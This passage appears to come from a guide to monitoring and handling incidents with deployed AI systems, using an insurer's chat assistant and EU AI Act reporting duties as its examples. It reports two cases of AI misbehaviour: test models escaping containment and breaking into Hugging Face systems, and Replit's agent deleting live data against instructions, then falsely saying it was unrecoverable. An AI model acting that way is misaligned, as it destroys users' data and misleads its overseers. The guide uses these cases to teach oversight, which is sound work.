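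The insurer can find faults sooner by reading a larger share of the risky conversations. Suppose simple software marks 1,000 conversations a day as risky because they mention things like water damage or an empty house. Of the fault's 20 daily failures, 15 are in this group and five are among the other 19,000 conversations. Staff read the same number of conversations from each group.

| Conversations read each day | Chance of seeing the fault that day | Days for a 95% chance | Customers misinformed by then |
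|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 5% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 200 random | 18% | 15 | 300 |
| 25 risky and 25 others | 32% | 8 | 160 |
| 100 risky and 100 others | 79% | 2 | 40 |

Reading 50 well-chosen conversations therefore works better than reading 200 random ones, and it costs less. At three minutes per conversation and €600 per 7.5-hour working day, reading 50 conversations costs €200 a day, while reading 200 costs €800, twice what this fault costs customers. The higher cost may be worth paying in the weeks after a launch or a major change, but not indefinitely.

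**Correcting the estimate.** Deliberately reading risky conversations makes the assistant look worse than it is. In the larger targeted sample, staff would find about 1.5 failures a day in 200 conversations, or 0.76%, although the true rate is 0.1%. To correct this, the insurer weights each group by its share of the traffic, as it did when testing rare topics:

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.026% ≈ 0.1%

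The corrected figure is unbiased but noisy from day to day. A single failure among the 100 ordinary conversations raises that day's estimate by almost one percentage point, so the insurer should average over several weeks before drawing conclusions.

The method also depends on knowing where the risk is. If all 20 failures were in conversations the software had not marked, the chance of seeing one would fall to 10% a day, and reaching a 95% chance would take 29 days. Half of the sample should therefore still come from ordinary conversations.

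The overall failure rate can also rise because customers ask different questions, even if the assistant hasn't changed. After a storm, for example, more customers ask about water damage, and the rate rises if the assistant is worse at those questions. The insurer should compare failure rates within each topic before concluding that the model has become worse. The extra mistakes do harm either way, but the remedy may be to assign more staff to that topic.

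### Deciding in advance what sets off an alarm

One participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. The insurer can avoid that problem by giving each signal a limit, a first response and a person with the authority to carry it out. These limits are illustrative.

| Signal | Limit | First response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promises about the same exclusion | Two in a week | Pass that topic to staff | Product manager |
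| Another person's address in an answer | One | Switch off the lookup tool | Head of IT |
| Share of conversations handed to staff | Below 3% or above 7% for a day | Check the filters, search and model version | Product manager |
| Cost per conversation | Double the usual for an hour | Limit messages per visitor | Head of security |
| Complaint that the assistant promised cover | One | Read the conversation the same day | Head of claims |

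A drop in a monitored metric can matter as much as a rise. If the cost per conversation suddenly falls, for example, the answers may have become shorter and no longer include the statement that the customer can still submit a claim.

### Privacy limits on reading conversations

Customers tell the assistant things they may not expect a stranger to read, for example that their house is empty because they are in hospital. Under EU data protection law, staff may read conversations to check quality, but the insurer needs a legal basis, must tell customers, and may use only the personal data it needs for that purpose. Its data protection assessment should therefore cover the monitoring as well as the assistant.

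Software can remove names, addresses and policy numbers before anyone reads a conversation, but the date and details of a house fire may still be enough to identify the family. Rao and colleagues cite research that makes a similar point about incident reports on AI agents.

Removing details also hides some failures. A reader who sees only the word "address" can't tell whether the assistant gave a customer their own address or a former partner's. The insurer should have software check the full text for this kind of leak and send only suspicious cases to a few authorised employees.

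Deleting conversations early protects customers but destroys evidence. If the insurer deletes them after 30 days and takes six weeks to decide a claim, it can't compare the assistant's answer with the decision. Keeping the text for 90 days would allow that comparison and match the assistant's review schedule. After that, the insurer could delete the text but keep the version numbers, times and failure counts.

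### EU duties to monitor and report

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 72, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

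Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

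- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, as soon as it has established a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets these limits:

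| Incident | Latest date for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

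The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of an incident, even if the vendor doesn't yet know about it. If a retailer takes ten days to tell the vendor about a problem with a hiring tool, the vendor may have only five days left to report it. The vendor's contract should therefore require customers to report suspected incidents within a day or so.

Providers generally report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority when the same company, or group of companies, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on.

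The July 2026 amendment postponed Article 26, but not Articles 72 and 73, which belong to another chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, these two articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 before then, although this is not explicit in the amendment. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting in September 2025, about eight weeks after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

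The insurer's customer assistant is probably not high-risk, so a false promise of cover would not require a report under Article 73. The ranking tool could require one if it unlawfully disadvantages applicants who write in a second language, because that may breach their fundamental rights. The insurer built the tool and uses it, so it has the duties of both provider and deployer.

Other laws have their own reporting rules. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial companies report major IT incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and also report AI incidents under the AI Act only if fundamental rights are involved. If the assistant reveals a customer's address to a former partner, the GDPR requires the insurer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming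 aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. For this leak, the insurer would also have to warn the customer without undue delay.

These duties assume that companies can monitor their systems reliably. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, argues that regulation has advanced faster than the available methods. Until standards catch up, a company should record why it chose its sample size and which faults that sample could miss. It should not shrink the sample to avoid finding faults, because Article 72 requires providers to collect data actively.

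Providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report incidents to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a case from July 2026. During one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, the models being tested got out of the environment meant to contain them and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

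A builder could not have prevented the July incident or seen it in its own logs. But a builder that had downloaded a model from Hugging Face would have had good reason to compare its copy with an earlier copy. Builders should therefore monitor their suppliers' incident notices as well as their own alarms.

### When the records are split between companies

Suppose a faulty server at the model provider causes an insurer's product to promise cover that the policy doesn't provide. The insurer's log contains the question, the correct clause and the strange answer. The provider's log may record a server update at that moment, but not that a customer ordered repairs, so neither company can explain the incident alone.

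Pratt and Tanjaya write in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that, across the industry, model providers may have no access to data about how people use a product, while the companies that have it may be unable to share it because of privacy rules or competition. If the companies haven't agreed on who is responsible for what, each can blame another.

The insurer can reduce the problem before anything goes wrong. For each conversation, its log should contain:

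- the time of each message, tool call and handover to staff
- the versions of the model, prompt, filters and policy documents
- the passages that the search returned
- what each filter blocked or let through
- the provider's own identification number for each request

That number lets the provider find the matching entry in its logs, if the entry still exists. If the provider deletes logs after 30 days and the first complaint arrives after 47, the entry will be gone. The contract should therefore set how long the provider keeps its logs and how quickly it will help with an incident. If the provider is not allowed to keep customers' text that long, it could keep technical records, such as the server and software version that handled each request.

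### Responding to an incident

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted live data belonging to a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Zhao and colleagues mention the case, without naming Replit, because the company separated development databases from live ones only after the deletion. Responding to an incident like this, or to a fault in the insurer's assistant, takes five steps.

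**Containing the harm** comes before understanding its cause. Lemkin's instruction was only text given to the model, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Removing that permission would have protected the data whatever the model produced.

The insurer should likewise choose the smallest measure that is sure to work. Suppose staff find two false promises about empty houses in one week. A new line in the prompt might not help, and switching off the assistant would send 20,000 conversations a day to the call centre. The insurer could instead pass to staff every conversation that mentions an empty house, about 40 a day.

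Before correcting anything, the team should suspend automatic deletion and copy the conversations, prompt, policy documents, search index and settings. The assistant's answers vary, so the fault may not appear again.

The model's explanation of an incident is not a reliable record, as Replit's case shows. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the data. To find out what happened, a company needs a log of the commands the software ran and the state of the database before and after.

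**The insurer should notify the people affected.** The team finds that the assistant has made about ten false promises a day since the insurer loaded new policy documents 12 days ago, so about 120 customers are affected. Calling them takes ten minutes each, or 20 hours in total, and costs €1,600. If 1% of them would otherwise spend €2,000 on repairs, the calls prevent losses of up to €2,400. The calls are worth making even if they save less, because a customer who has already ordered repairs may still be able to cancel.

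The insurer should also tell the model provider if the provider could be at fault, and check whether any legal deadline has started. It shouldn't wait until it knows the cause. On the first day, it is enough to send the customer a short message saying that an earlier answer may be wrong and asking them to wait for a decision.

To find the cause, the team can, for example, replay ten of the failed conversations five times each, changing one part of the product at a time.

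| Version replayed | Wrong answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was during the incident | 31 |
| Previous policy documents | 1 |
| Previous prompt | 33 |
| Previous model version | 29 |

The new documents are the problem, because the exclusion for empty houses is now in a table that the search software can't read. This test works only if the insurer has kept the old versions, and the insurer can't rerun a model that the provider has retired.

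The team should also ask why nobody caught the fault earlier. Its rule was to write new test questions for every clause whose wording had changed, but only the layout of this clause had changed. Replit's case also had more than one cause, since the agent ignored an instruction and its permissions allowed it to do damage. Making the agent follow instructions more reliably would still have left live data exposed to its next mistake.

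The insurer should reopen the assessment. It should correct the risk register, add the failed conversations to its permanent tests, and apply its rule on new documents to layout changes too. It should also look for the same fault elsewhere. If the drafting aid searches the same documents, employees may have put the false promise into letters.

Where possible, a remedy should cover the whole class of failure. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the separation of databases for customers generally and work on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Restoring Lemkin's data would have repaired the damage but left other customers at risk.

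Before the assistant answers questions about empty houses again, it should answer 300 new test questions on the topic correctly. That would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1%, or about one false promise every two or three days. An executive should sign the decision to return the topic to the assistant, and staff should then read every conversation on it for the first two weeks, which takes two hours a day.
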